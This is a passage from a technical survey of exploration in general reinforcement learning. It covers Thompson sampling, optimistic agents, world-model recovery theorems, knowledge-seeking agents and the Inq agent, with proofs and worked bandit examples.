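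*Adaptive linear quadratic optimal control for discrete-time stochastic systems* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) reaches the optimum by adding noise instead of biasing the cost. It uses weighted least squares, whose estimates converge for every $\theta$, even without excitation or Gaussian noise. *Stochastic Adaptive Control for Systems with Nonlinear Parameterization* (2026) extends this kind of convergence to some nonlinear models. The estimates may converge to a false value, and Campi and Kumar had warned that weighting loses the guarantee of a correct estimate even in directions with unlimited information. Liu and Zhao's added noise, which fades more slowly than $t^{-1/5}$, restores correctness for every part of the system that the input or the noise can reach.

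They prove that their controller is optimal whenever the Riccati equation, the standard equation for the optimal gain, has a solution that stabilises the system. The controller can be optimal even if some of the model's coefficients are wrong. If part of the state follows $x_{t+1} = A_3 x_t$, with no input or noise acting on it, and starts at zero, it stays at zero. No inputs can then reveal $A_3$, so a model with the wrong $A_3$ is fully equivalent to the true system from that starting state.

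## Agents that explore only where reward may be gained

Campi and Kumar's controller achieves optimal performance without fully identifying its system, because it tries only what might perform better. Agents can follow the same principle in far more general environments, including ones that never return to an earlier state. Such an agent tests an action only if the best policy in some plausible candidate environment would take it. The agent comes to act optimally, in one of several senses, but it may stay wrong about actions that it has no reason to take.

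### Thompson sampling

Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for bandits. Leike and colleagues study a version for any countable model class, in which the agent repeats two steps:

1. Draw an environment $\rho$ at random from the posterior.
2. Follow the optimal policy for $\rho$ for one effective horizon.

The effective horizon is the smallest number of steps after which at most a fraction $\varepsilon_t$ of the total discount weight remains. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon_t = 0.01$, it is 44 steps. The agent lets $\varepsilon_t$ shrink to zero, so the horizon slowly gets longer.

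The reward-maximising bandit agent permanently stopped playing arm B once its posterior weight on 0.7 had fallen to 0.155. A Thompson sampling agent with the same posterior still draws 0.7 with probability 0.155 in each block, and plays B when it does. Playing arm A leaves the posterior unchanged, so this probability doesn't shrink while the agent plays A. The agent therefore returns to B with probability one and, if 0.7 is the true value, eventually learns that it is.

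This persistence can lose a lot of reward. Leike and colleagues describe a class of $n$ bandits in which arm 1 always gives a reward of $1-\varepsilon$, one of $n$ other arms gives 1, and the rest give 0. With $n = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the Bayes-optimal agent pulls arm 1 forever and loses 5 units of reward in the first 100 steps, compared with an agent that knows the right arm. The Thompson sampling agent loses about 50 units because it tries about 50 wrong arms first, but it then earns the full reward at every step.

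### Three grades of optimality

Let $\Delta_t = V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})$ be the agent's shortfall at step $t$, the difference between the best value possible from its current history and the value of its own policy. A policy is asymptotically optimal if the shortfall goes to zero in every environment in the model class. The main grades differ in the kind of convergence:

- Strong: $\Delta_t \to 0$ with probability one.
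- Weak: $\frac1n \sum_{t=1}^n \Delta_t \to 0$ with probability one.
- In mean: $\mathbb{E}[\Delta_t] \to 0$.

Lattimore and Hutter introduced the strong and weak grades of asymptotic optimality. All three grades compare the agent only with the best that is still possible. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) points out that an agent stuck in a trap therefore counts as acting optimally.

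Strong optimality implies both weak optimality and optimality in mean, but neither of those two implies the other. An agent that errs at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, as in the earlier example, can be weakly optimal but not optimal in mean. An agent can also be optimal in mean but not weakly optimal. Suppose time is divided into blocks that start at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the agent errs throughout the $k$-th block with probability $1/k$, independently of the other blocks. The probability of an error at a given step goes to zero as time goes on. But the sum of $1/k$ is infinite, so with probability one the agent errs throughout infinitely many blocks, and at the end of each of these it has erred in at least half of its steps so far.

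### Why the agent's value converges

Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is optimal in mean for every countable class that contains the truth. The theorem holds for any positive prior weights, so a dogmatic prior can delay this optimality but can't prevent it.

The proof begins with the martingale argument, which shows that the posterior weight of each environment converges with probability one. After some step, a finite set of environments holds nearly all the weight, and each of them keeps a weight of at least some $w_{\min} > 0$. The true environment $\mu$ is in this set because its weight never goes to zero.

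The survivors also come to agree about what will happen under the agent's policy $\pi$. To show this, Leike and colleagues take the average distance between the candidates' forecasts of the whole future and the mixture's forecast:

$$F_t = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\; D\big(\nu^{\pi}, \xi^{\pi} \mid h_{<t}\big),$$

where $D$ is the total variation distance. Since $\xi^\pi \ge w(\mu)\,\mu^\pi$,

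$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu^\pi}[F_t] \;\le\; \frac{1}{w(\mu)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi^\pi}[F_t] \;=\; \frac{1}{w(\mu)} \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu)\; \mathbb{E}_{\nu^\pi}\big[D(\nu^\pi, \xi^\pi \mid h_{<t})\big].$$

Each expectation on the right goes to zero by Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, applied as if $\nu$ were the truth, so $F_t$ goes to zero in mean.

On-policy agreement was of little use to the agent that always pulled the left lever. It is useful here because the agent's policy is a random mixture of the survivors' optimal policies. Suppose we look one effective horizon ahead from some step in the middle of a block. The agent follows the optimal policy $\pi^*_\nu$ of a given survivor $\nu$ for all that time if it draws $\nu$ both for this block and for the next, which has a probability of at least $w_{\min}^2$. So if $\mu$ and another survivor $\rho$ make different predictions for $\pi^*_\nu$,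 their predictions for the agent's actual policy $\pi$ differ too:

$$D_m\big(\mu^{\pi}, \rho^{\pi}\big) \;\ge\; w_{\min}^2\; D_m\big(\mu^{\pi^*_\nu}, \rho^{\pi^*_\nu}\big),$$

where $D_m$ covers events up to the end of the horizon. If the smallest surviving weight is 0.1, a disagreement of 0.1 about some survivor's optimal policy becomes an on-policy disagreement of at least 0.001. Since the on-policy disagreements go to zero, the disagreements about the survivors' optimal policies do too.

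Now suppose the agent has drawn $\rho$, and that $\rho$ and $\mu$ agree to within $\eta$ about the value of $\pi^*_\rho$ and of $\pi^*_\mu$. Then

$$V_\mu^{\pi^*_\rho} \;\ge\; V_\rho^{\pi^*_\rho} - \eta \;\ge\; V_\rho^{\pi^*_\mu} - \eta \;\ge\; V_\mu^{\pi^*_\mu} - 2\eta.$$

The middle inequality holds because $\pi^*_\rho$ is the best policy in $\rho$. So the agent's policy is within $2\eta$ of the best possible, even if $\rho$ is false.

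The argument proves convergence in mean but not with probability one, because a little weight always remains on candidates outside the good set, and the agent occasionally draws one of them. It also gives no rate of convergence. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues think concrete rates are probably impossible for classes this large (*On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality*).

The theorem allows any discount function, including one that gives the reward at step $k$ weight $1/(k(k+1))$. Lattimore and Hutter show that under this discount function, no deterministic policy is even weakly optimal in all deterministic computable environments. Half of the remaining weight at step $t$ lies beyond step $2t$, so the agent's horizon grows in proportion to $t$.

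### Errors that never stop

Leike and colleagues also give an example in which Thompson sampling errs infinitely often with probability one. An agent receives a reward of 0.5 per step at home. It can also walk down a corridor to a door, which takes two steps without reward. Halfway along, it can turn back, which takes one step without reward. In environment $\nu_k$, the door opens at step $k$, and the agent can receive a reward of 1 behind it. In $\nu_\infty$, the door never opens.

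Suppose $\nu_\infty$ is the truth. A visit to the locked door at step $t$ rules out every $\nu_k$ with $k \le t$, but not those in which the door opens later. Each remaining $\nu_k$ keeps at least its prior weight until the agent next tries the door. After step $k$, every new draw therefore has at least a fixed chance of sending the agent back down the corridor, so the agent goes back infinitely often with probability one.

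Halfway along, the agent's best option is to turn back, which is worth $\gamma/2$. But it is committed to its draw and walks on, so the value of its policy is at most $\gamma^2/2$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ these values are 0.45 and 0.405. The shortfall is at least 0.045 on every trip, so it can't go to zero with probability one.

The trips become rarer because less prior weight remains on doors that open later. If the weight of $\nu_k$ falls like $1/k^2$ and the blocks have a fixed length, the time between trips grows roughly in proportion to the agent's age. The trips then take up a share of its time that tends to zero, which is compatible with weak optimality. Cohen and colleagues describe Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, but Leike and colleagues proved only that it is optimal in mean and left open whether it is weakly optimal.

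Lattimore and Hutter's proof that no deterministic policy can be strongly optimal uses an environment in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5 and the other gives none. In an alternative environment, the second action gives a reward of 1, but only after the agent has taken it for a long unbroken stretch that covers a quarter of its discounted future. An agent that never completes such a stretch misses this reward if it exists. But a deterministic agent that starts one is committed to finishing it, so in the original environment its value is then at most 0.375, when it could be 0.5. A Thompson sampling agent is just as committed within a block, because it randomises only between blocks.

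Leike and colleagues expect that an agent that draws again at every step could be strongly optimal, given strong assumptions about the discount function. Halfway down the corridor, such an agent would most likely draw $\nu_\infty$ and turn back, so its value there would be close to the best possible. It would reach the door only by drawing an open-door environment twice in a row, but the chance of this doesn't shrink while the door remains untried, so the agent would get there eventually. Cohen and colleagues later proved that strong optimality is possible, using an agent that seeks information and decides afresh at every step.

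### What the agent ends up knowing

Leike and colleagues conclude that the posterior concentrates on environments that the agent cannot distinguish from the true one, but generally not on the true one alone. These environments match the true one under every policy that is optimal in at least one of them. This is stronger than on-policy equivalence for a single fixed policy but weaker than full equivalence, because the environments may differ on actions that none of these optimal policies takes.

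In the two-lever machine with three candidates, the left lever gives a reward with probability 0.5 in all of them, and the right lever with probability 0.9 in A, 0.1 in B and 0.3 in C. If B is true, the agent eventually draws A and pulls right for 44 steps. This nearly eliminates A and typically leaves odds of about 170 to 1 for B over C. The agent then almost never pulls right again, because left is the better lever in both B and C, so C keeps a weight of roughly 0.6 percent forever.

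An agent can therefore explore enough to act optimally and still not meet the standard of the convergence claim, which requires correct predictions for every plan. Leike and colleagues think a reward-seeking agent doesn't need correct predictions about all actions, because these require it to understand even the parts of the environment that it knows offer little reward. In *Exploration Potential* (2016), Leike proposes a measure of exploration that takes rewards into account, and presents it as a necessary and sufficient criterion for asymptotic optimality. Information gain ignores rewards, so it also counts what the agent learns about useless levers.

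### An earlier proof with stronger assumptions

In *Convergence of the Bayesian Control Rule*, Ortega and Braun (2010) had already studied an agent that draws a new candidate at every step. They assume a finite list of candidates, each paired with a controller designed for it. They prove that the probability of each action converges, with probability one, to the probability that the right controller would give it. This is a stronger kind of convergence than Leike and colleagues obtain, but it requires two further assumptions.

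One assumption, boundedness, concerns the sum of the log likelihood ratios of the truth to some rival over the steps at which the agent follows a particular candidate's controller. With high probability, this sum must stay within a fixed distance of its expected value, however many steps there are. Ortega and Braun compare this to ergodicity, but taken literally, the assumption excludes even simple bandits. In environment A, the log odds of A over B after $n$ pulls of the right lever have a standard deviation of about $1.3\sqrt{n}$, which exceeds any fixed distance as $n$ grows. Ortega and Braun use the assumption to show that the truth keeps some of its posterior weight, but this follows from the martingale argument without assuming boundedness.

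The other assumption, consistency, is that if a candidate makes the same predictions as the truth under the truth's own controller, the candidate's controller must also come to choose the same actions as the truth's. Otherwise, two candidates could agree about one region of the environment, and their controllers could both keep the agent inside it while choosing different actions there. The agent might then never find out which candidate is right, and its action probabilities would not converge to the right ones. Leike and colleagues don't need this assumption because they ask only that the value converge, and two different policies can have the same value.

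### Optimistic agents

In *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, Sunehag and Hutter (2012) replace the random draw with a deterministic rule. Their agent picks the candidate environment in which it could achieve the highest value and follows the optimal policy for that environment.

Suppose first that there are finitely many candidates and all are deterministic. The agent keeps its choice until an observation contradicts it, then discards that candidate and picks again. Because it can discard only finitely many candidates, it eventually settles on one that is never contradicted. That candidate correctly predicts the agent's rewards, and the value it predicted was at least as high as the best value possible under any other remaining candidate, including the truth. So the agent gets the best value possible in the true environment. Sunehag and Hutter also bound the number of steps at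 which the agent falls short of this value by more than a chosen amount. With ten candidates and $\gamma = 0.9$, it falls short by more than one percent of the scale's maximum at no more than 460 steps.

Random observations may never strictly contradict a false candidate. In that case the agent permanently drops any candidate whose likelihood falls below a fraction $z$ of the highest likelihood on the list. By the inequality that limited how far the truth's weight can fall, the chance that a given rival ever becomes $1/z$ times as likely as the truth is at most $z$. So the agent keeps the truth with probability at least

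$$1 - z\,(|\mathcal{M}| - 1),$$

where $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of candidates. If it keeps the truth, its shortfall goes to zero. With ten candidates and $z = 0.001$, this happens with probability at least 0.991.

In the two-lever machine with candidates A and B, the optimist starts by pulling right, because A predicts a higher reward. With $z = 0.001$, it drops A once failures outnumber rewards by four. If B is true, this takes five pulls on average. If A is true, the chance of ever dropping it is $(1/9)^4$, or about 1 in 6,600, but the agent would then pull left forever. A smaller $z$ makes this mistake less likely, but the agent takes longer to drop a false candidate that predicts high rewards. Thompson sampling never rules out a candidate for good, so it avoids this permanent mistake but never stops testing.

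The optimist's guarantee requires a finite list of candidates, because with infinitely many the bound on the chance of discarding the true one is useless. Sunehag and Hutter extend the result to some compact classes, such as Markov decision processes with a given number of states, by keeping every candidate that is close enough to one that still fits the data. No optimist of this kind can always succeed in an arbitrary countable class, because the agent is deterministic and Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility proof applies to it.

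Optimism and Thompson sampling can both learn slowly because they avoid actions they already know to be inferior. Leike and colleagues report a result of Lattimore and Szepesvári about a bandit in which taking such actions is the most efficient way to learn. To illustrate, suppose that one of 100 levers gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0.5, and that an extra lever gives no reward but displays the number of the best one. No candidate's optimal policy uses the extra lever, because each candidate already specifies which lever is best. Both agents therefore try the other levers one by one and never pull the extra lever, which would identify the best one in a single step.

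### When acting well requires a model

With a single source of reward, an agent may never need to know whether the right lever gives a reward with probability 0.1 or 0.3. But if someone asks it to pull the right lever 100 times and bet beforehand on whether more than 20 of the pulls will be rewarded, it has to know which probability is correct.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turn this idea into a theorem. The environment is a finite Markov decision process without a fixed reward. The agent always sees the current state, the transition probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other. Given a goal, the agent follows a deterministic policy. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, such as reaching a certain state and then taking a certain action, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's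 chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the highest possible.

Given only the agent's policy, an outsider can then estimate every transition probability $p = p(s' \mid s,a)$ with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\,p\,(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The outsider asks the agent to take action $a$ in state $s$ many times, and to use its first move to bet on whether $s'$ will follow at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times. A competent agent bets on the more likely outcome. As $k$ increases, its bet switches near the expected number of occurrences of $s'$, so the switching point divided by the number of trials estimates $p$. In environment A, for example, a competent agent that bets on 100 pulls of the right lever switches near 90. If $\delta > 0$, the agent may bet wrongly when the two outcomes are about equally likely, which makes the switching point less precise.

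For $p = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.075 when $n = 101$ and 0.0075 when $n = 10{,}001$. The bound is less informative for rare transitions. With $n = 1001$ and $p = 0.001$, the error bound is about 0.0015, which is larger than the probability itself, so a competent agent may be ignorant of rare events. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals that it must reach at the very next step, its policy gives no non-trivial bound on any transition probability.

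They also tested the method on agents that violate the assumptions, training them on random trajectories from an environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to any of them. Still, the average error of the recovered models was low, and it fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

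The theorem addresses a different question from the convergence claim, because it assumes a competent agent and does not explain how exploration could make an agent competent. Its assumptions also exclude doors that lock and doors that open at step $k$. But it gives a reason why the Thompson sampling agent can remain ignorant while the competent agent can't. Pulling the useless lever is part of some goal, so the competent agent has to know about it.

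Richens and colleagues say an agent "contains" a model in the sense that its policy determines the transition probabilities, which doesn't show that the agent plans with them. The result also depends on measuring success in the real environment. If the agent is instead nearly optimal according to its own beliefs, the same procedure recovers those beliefs, which may be false.

### Random policies and hidden states

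*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, provided that $\delta < \tfrac12$. This limit is needed because an agent that decides each bet by tossing a coin has at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its bets reveal nothing. Below the limit, the error still shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, though with larger constants.

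For deterministic agents, Cifuentes shows that much simpler bets are enough. The outsider asks the agent to choose between a bet that $s'$ will occur on each of the next $r$ trials and a bet that it will occur on none of the next $q$. If the agent is nearly indifferent between betting on three occurrences in a row and betting on ten misses in a row, $p$ must be close to 0.3, since $0.3^3 \approx 0.027$ and $0.7^{10} \approx 0.028$. With such bets the error shrinks like $(\ln n)/n$, faster than in the original theorem.

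The theorem also holds when the agent gets only partial or unreliable information about the state, and even when all states look the same. The goals in the proof have no deadline, so an agent that moves at random will eventually complete the required trials without knowing where it is. The only skill it needs is choosing the right bet at the start, and the right bet depends on the true transition probabilities.

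But these goals refer to the hidden states, so the agent can succeed without finding out that it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent for which all states look the same could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities. This limits what the extended theorem implies about learning. If all states look the same and the agent gets no other feedback, every candidate table of transition probabilities predicts the same observations. The tables are therefore fully equivalent from every history, and the posterior always equals the prior. An agent that places the right bets can't have learned to do so from its own observations.

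## An agent that explores to learn which environment it is in

A Thompson sampling agent takes an action only if doing so would be best for reward in some environment it considers plausible, so it may never learn what a useless lever does. An agent that has to predict the results of every plan needs another reason to try such actions, which can be the information it expects to gain. Agents that explore for this reason come closest to satisfying the convergence claim in its general form, since their environment may change over time, never return to an earlier state, and contain doors that lock.

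### How much an observation teaches

Suppose the agent has seen the history $h_{<t}$ and then sees a continuation $h'$ of one or more steps. The information gain is the KL divergence between its posteriors after and before the continuation:

$$\mathrm{IG}(h' \mid h_{<t}) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu \mid h_{<t}h') \ln \frac{w(\nu \mid h_{<t}h')}{w(\nu \mid h_{<t})}.$$

The gain is never negative, and it is zero only if no weight has changed. In the two-lever machine with equal weights, one right pull moves the weight of A to 0.9 or 0.1, and the gain is 0.368 either way. A left pull leaves the weights unchanged, so its gain is zero.

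The agent can't know the gain in advance, but it can compute the gain it should expect from any plan $\alpha$ for the next $m$ steps. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of weights inside the logarithm equals the ratio of $\nu$'s probability for $h'$ to the mixture's. Averaging over the mixture's predictions therefore gives

$$V^{\mathrm{IG}}(\alpha, h_{<t}) = \sum_{h'} \xi^{\alpha}(h' \mid h_{<t})\,\mathrm{IG}(h' \mid h_{<t}) = \sum_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} w(\nu \mid h_{<t}) \sum_{h'} \nu^{\alpha}(h' \mid h_{<t}) \ln \frac{\nu^{\alpha}(h' \mid h_{<t})}{\xi^{\alpha}(h' \mid h_{<t})}.$$

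The inner sum is the KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}_m(\nu^\alpha \,\|\, \xi^\alpha)$ between the candidate's predictions for the plan and the mixture's. So the more the candidates' predictions for a plan differ, the more the agent expects to learn from it. The convergence proofs below depend on this identity because it relates changes in beliefs to prediction errors.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* defines information gain differently, as the fall in the entropy of the posterior, where the entropy of a set of weights is

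$$\mathrm{Ent}(w) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu) \ln\frac{1}{w(\nu)}.$$

For a single observation, the two definitions can give values with opposite signs. Suppose the weight of A is 0.9 and pulling the right lever gives no reward. The weight falls to 0.5, so the agent is less certain and its entropy rises by 0.368, but the KL divergence is 0.511 because its beliefs have changed a lot. The expected values still agree, and both are 0.146 for this pull.

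When we add up the expected falls in entropy over time, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the starting entropy $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$ minus the expected final entropy. Entropy can't be negative, so the agent's total expected information gain over its whole future is at most $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$, whatever policy it follows. For 100 equally likely environments, this bound is $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$.

### Surprise is not information

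Orseau proposed the first agents of this kind in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011). He wanted an agent whose only goal is to explore, so that it needs no teacher to define its rewards. His early designs, the Shannon and square agents, seek observations to which the mixture assigns low probability. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes their motive as "an intrinsic desire for surprise".

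In the Shannon version, the surprise of an observation $o$ is $\ln(1/\xi(o))$. The surprise the agent expects from an action has two parts:

$$\sum_o \xi(o) \ln\frac{1}{\xi(o)} = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu \,\|\, \xi) + \sum_\nu w(\nu) \sum_o \nu(o) \ln \frac{1}{\nu(o)}.$$

The first part is the expected information gain. The second is the randomness that would remain even if the agent knew which environment it was in. If every candidate environment is deterministic, the second part is zero, and an agent that seeks surprise also seeks information. In a noisy environment, the two goals differ.

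The left lever gives a reward with probability 0.5 under both A and B, so the agent learns nothing about which environment it is in by pulling it. Its expected surprise is always $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, the highest possible with two outcomes. The right lever has the same expected surprise at first, but after one right pull, the predicted probability of a reward from that lever is 0.82 or 0.18, and its expected surprise drops to 0.471. The agent then pulls left forever, with a weight of 0.1 still on one of the two candidates. Planning further ahead doesn't help, because no plan has a higher expected surprise than pulling left at every step.

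Orseau gave a more familiar example in an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), where he said the agent might stare at a detuned television forever. Aslanides reproduced the effect in *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents in small grid-worlds. He put a tile that emits random observations next to the agent's starting position. The Shannon and square agents stopped there and explored no further, while an agent that sought information gain ignored the tile because watching it did not change the posterior.

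Seeking surprise can fail even without noise if the environment may end. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with two candidate environments and two actions. The first action ends the environment with probability 0.9 and otherwise reveals which candidate is true. The second ends it with probability 0.5 and reveals nothing. The expected surprise is 0.432 bits for the first action and 0.5 bits for the second, so the agent chooses the second and doesn't learn which candidate is true. This calculation assigns no surprise to the ending itself, as happens when the mixture's probabilities sum to less than one, which is true of Solomonoff's mixture before rescaling.

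### The knowledge-seeking agent

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) replaced surprise with information gain as the quantity the agent maximizes. Their agent, KL-KSA, works with any countable class of environments, even if the environments are random. They prove that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, a guarantee that no on-policy theorem provides.

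If the prior has finite entropy, a short argument explains why. Let $V^*_t$ be the highest total information gain that the agent can expect over its whole future after $h_{<t}$, and suppose that it follows a policy $\pi$ that attains this maximum. Then

$$V^*_t = g_t + \mathbb{E}_{\xi^\pi}\big[V^*_{t+1} \mid h_{<t}\big],$$

where $g_t \ge 0$ is the gain it expects from the next step. So $V^*_t$ is a non-negative supermartingale under the agent's own mixture, and it converges with probability one. Its expected value is the gain still to come. This goes to zero, because the total is at most $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$, so the limit of $V^*_t$ must be zero. Any event with probability zero under the mixture also has probability zero under the truth, so $V^*_t$ goes to zero with $\mu^\pi$-probability one too.

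Now take any other policy $\pi'$ that the agent could adopt. The truth's term in the posterior-weighted sum is at most the whole sum, so

$$w(\mu \mid h_{<t})\,\mathrm{KL}_\infty\big(\mu^{\pi'} \,\|\, \xi^{\pi'} \mid h_{<t}\big) \;\le\; V^{\mathrm{IG}}(\pi', h_{<t}) \;\le\; V^*_t,$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_\infty$ covers the whole future. The truth's weight stays above zero, by the martingale argument for the passive observer. The KL divergence must therefore go to zero, and it does so for every policy at once. In the limit, the mixture is fully equivalent to the true environment from wherever the agent then stands.

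The argument assumes that some policy attains the maximum and that the agent carries it out. Suppose an experiment would be equally informative today or tomorrow. An agent that makes a new plan each day could postpone the experiment forever, because postponing it by a day loses nothing. The agents in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* avoid this problem by planning up to a fixed date.

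KL-KSA doesn't have to balance learning against reward, so it chooses every action for what it can learn. Suppose the left lever gives a reward with probability 0.5, and the right lever with probability either 0.1 or 0.3. KL-KSA will keep pulling the right lever to find out which. Each pull gives up expected reward, and the answer can't help it earn more because the left lever is better in either case.

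### Inq

Lattimore's BayesExp combines a knowledge seeker with a reward seeker. Whenever the best exploratory policy is expected to yield more information than a threshold, which slowly goes to zero, BayesExp follows that policy for a whole effective horizon. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest expected reward. BayesExp is weakly optimal, but its value drops each time it begins an exploratory phase, because it commits to the whole phase. Thompson sampling has the same drawback because it commits to whole blocks.

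Cohen and colleagues avoid such commitments with their Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq. An expedition of length $m$ is the $m$-step plan with the highest expected information gain. At every step, Inq may start an expedition of any length or continue one that began up to $m-1$ steps ago. The probability that it takes an expedition's next action is a constant $\eta > 0$ times the information gain expected when the expedition began, capped at $1/(m^2(m+1))$. With the remaining probability, Inq takes the action that maximises expected discounted reward under its mixture. The cap keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than one. An expedition of length $m$ has $m$ possible starting times, so expeditions of that length have a total probability of at most $1/(m(m+1))$, and these bounds sum to one over all $m$.

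To complete an expedition, Inq may have to choose it again at every step. It chooses a two-step expedition with probability at most 1/12 each time, so the probability of choosing one twice in a row is at most 1/144. Choosing again at each step lets Inq abandon an expedition partway. A Thompson sampling agent halfway down the corridor to the locked door must keep walking, whereas Inq most likely turns back.

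The reward-maximising bandit agent quit arm B when its weight on 0.7 had fallen to 0.155. At that weight, another pull of B has an expected information gain of 0.044, so with $\eta = 1$ Inq pulls B with a probability of at least 0.044 at every step. Pulling arm A gives no information, so this probability stays the same until Inq next pulls B. If B is the worse arm, each pull typically lowers the expected gain from the next, and the waits between pulls grow by about 40 percent each time. The probability of a pull then falls roughly like $1/t$, which is slow enough that Inq never stops testing B.

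In that example, a fixed schedule of exploration with probability $1/t$ would work just as well. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* points out that such schedules fail if the environment rarely offers the chance to learn. Suppose the right lever is connected only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. An agent that explores with probability $1/t$ has a 29 percent chance of never pulling it at one of those steps. A schedule whose exploration probability falls more slowly would help here but would fail if the opportunities were rarer still. Counting visits to states does not help either, because such an environment may never return to the same state. Inq's probability of pulling the lever depends on how much it expects to learn from the pull, so the probability is as high at step 1,048,576 as at step 2 if Inq has learned nothing in between.

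### The proof

Fix an expedition length $m$. Let $V_t$ be the expected information gain of the best $m$-step expedition starting at step $t$, and let $\rho_t = \min\{1/(m^2(m+1)),\, \eta V_t\}$. Let $\pi$ be Inq's policy, including the steps when it seeks reward. The proof that Inq's predictions converge has three stages.

With $\mu^\pi$-probability one, the posterior weight on the true environment, $w(\mu \mid h_{<t})$, stays bounded away from zero. The martingale argument shows this for every policy $\pi$, so it holds for Inq's policy.

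The probability of exploring goes to zero because there is only a finite amount to learn. Inq chooses each later action of an expedition with the same probability as the first, since this probability depends on the gain expected at the start. It therefore follows the entire expedition with a probability of at least $\rho_t^m$. Information gain is never negative, so whatever else Inq might do can't reduce the expected total below this part of it:

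$$\rho_t^{m}\, V_t \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi^\pi}\big[\,\mathrm{IG}(h_{t:t+m-1} \mid h_{<t}) \;\big|\; h_{<t}\,\big].$$

Since $\rho_t \le \eta V_t$, the quantity $\rho_t^{m+1}$ is at most $\eta$ times the left side. Now add these inequalities over steps $1$, $m+1$, $2m+1$ and so on. The corresponding blocks of $m$ steps do not overlap, so the expected gains on the right add up to at most $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$. There are $m$ ways to position the blocks, and together they cover every step, so

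$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi^\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \rho_t^{m+1}\Big] \le m\,\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w).$$

This is an expectation under Inq's own beliefs. But $\xi^\pi \ge w(\mu)\,\mu^\pi$, so the expectation under the truth is at most $1/w(\mu)$ times as large:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu^\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \rho_t^{m+1}\Big] \le \frac{m\,\eta\,\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\mu)}.$$

If the prior has finite entropy, the sum is finite with $\mu^\pi$-probability one, and so $\rho_t$ goes to zero.

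With 100 equally likely environments and $m = \eta = 1$, the bound is $4.6 / 0.01$, or about 460, so Inq's one-step exploration probability exceeds 0.1 on at most 46,000 steps on average. The factor of 100 from $1/w(\mu)$ allows for the possibility that nearly all the exploration happens in the true environment. Inq usually explores much less than the bound allows. Suppose the environments differ only in which of 100 boxes contains a token, and Inq opens the boxes in random order. By symmetry, the expected sum is the same wherever the token is, so it is at most 4.6.

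The probability of exploring, summed over all expedition lengths and starting times, also goes to zero. Expeditions of length $M$ or more contribute at most $1/M$ at any step, because of the cap. Shorter expeditions contribute a finite number of terms, each of which goes to zero.

Finally, wrong predictions would keep exploration going. Let $\alpha$ be any plan for the next $m$ steps, and let $D_m$ be the total variation distance between the true and predicted probabilities of its results. By Pinsker's inequality and the identity for expected information gain,

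$$2\,D_m\big(\mu^\alpha, \xi^\alpha \mid h_{<t}\big)^2 \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}_m\big(\mu^\alpha \,\|\, \xi^\alpha \mid h_{<t}\big) \;\le\; \frac{V^{\mathrm{IG}}(\alpha, h_{<t})}{w(\mu \mid h_{<t})} \;\le\; \frac{V_t}{w(\mu \mid h_{<t})}.$$

Suppose that, infinitely often, the error for some plan was at least $\delta$. If the truth's weight never falls below $c$, then $V_t$ would be at least $2c\delta^2$ infinitely often. So $\rho_t$ would be at least the smaller of $1/(m^2(m+1))$ and $2\eta c\delta^2$ infinitely often, which contradicts the fact that $\rho_t$ goes to zero. Therefore, for every $m$,

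$$\max_{\alpha}\, D_m\big(\mu^{\alpha}, \xi^{\alpha} \mid h_{<t}\big) \to 0 \quad \text{with } \mu^\pi\text{-probability one.}$$

If an agent's exploration fades over time, it might fade faster than the agent's uncertainty. This can't happen with Inq, because its exploration fades only if the expected information from every $m$-step plan also fades.

The same inequality implies that, for any candidate environment $\nu$, the product of its weight and $\mathrm{KL}_m(\nu^\alpha \,\|\, \xi^\alpha)$ is at most $V_t$. Weights converge with probability one, so each candidate either loses all its weight or comes to agree with the mixture, and hence with the truth, about every $m$-step plan. Environments that differ only behind a door the agent cannot open can keep their weight forever.

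### What the proof requires

The convergence of Inq's predictions rests on four conditions:

- The model class is countable, and the true environment has positive prior weight.
- The prior has finite entropy.
- A most informative plan of each length exists. Finitely many actions and observations are enough for this.
- Whenever an expedition promises information, Inq has a positive chance of carrying it through, which decreases only as the promised information does.

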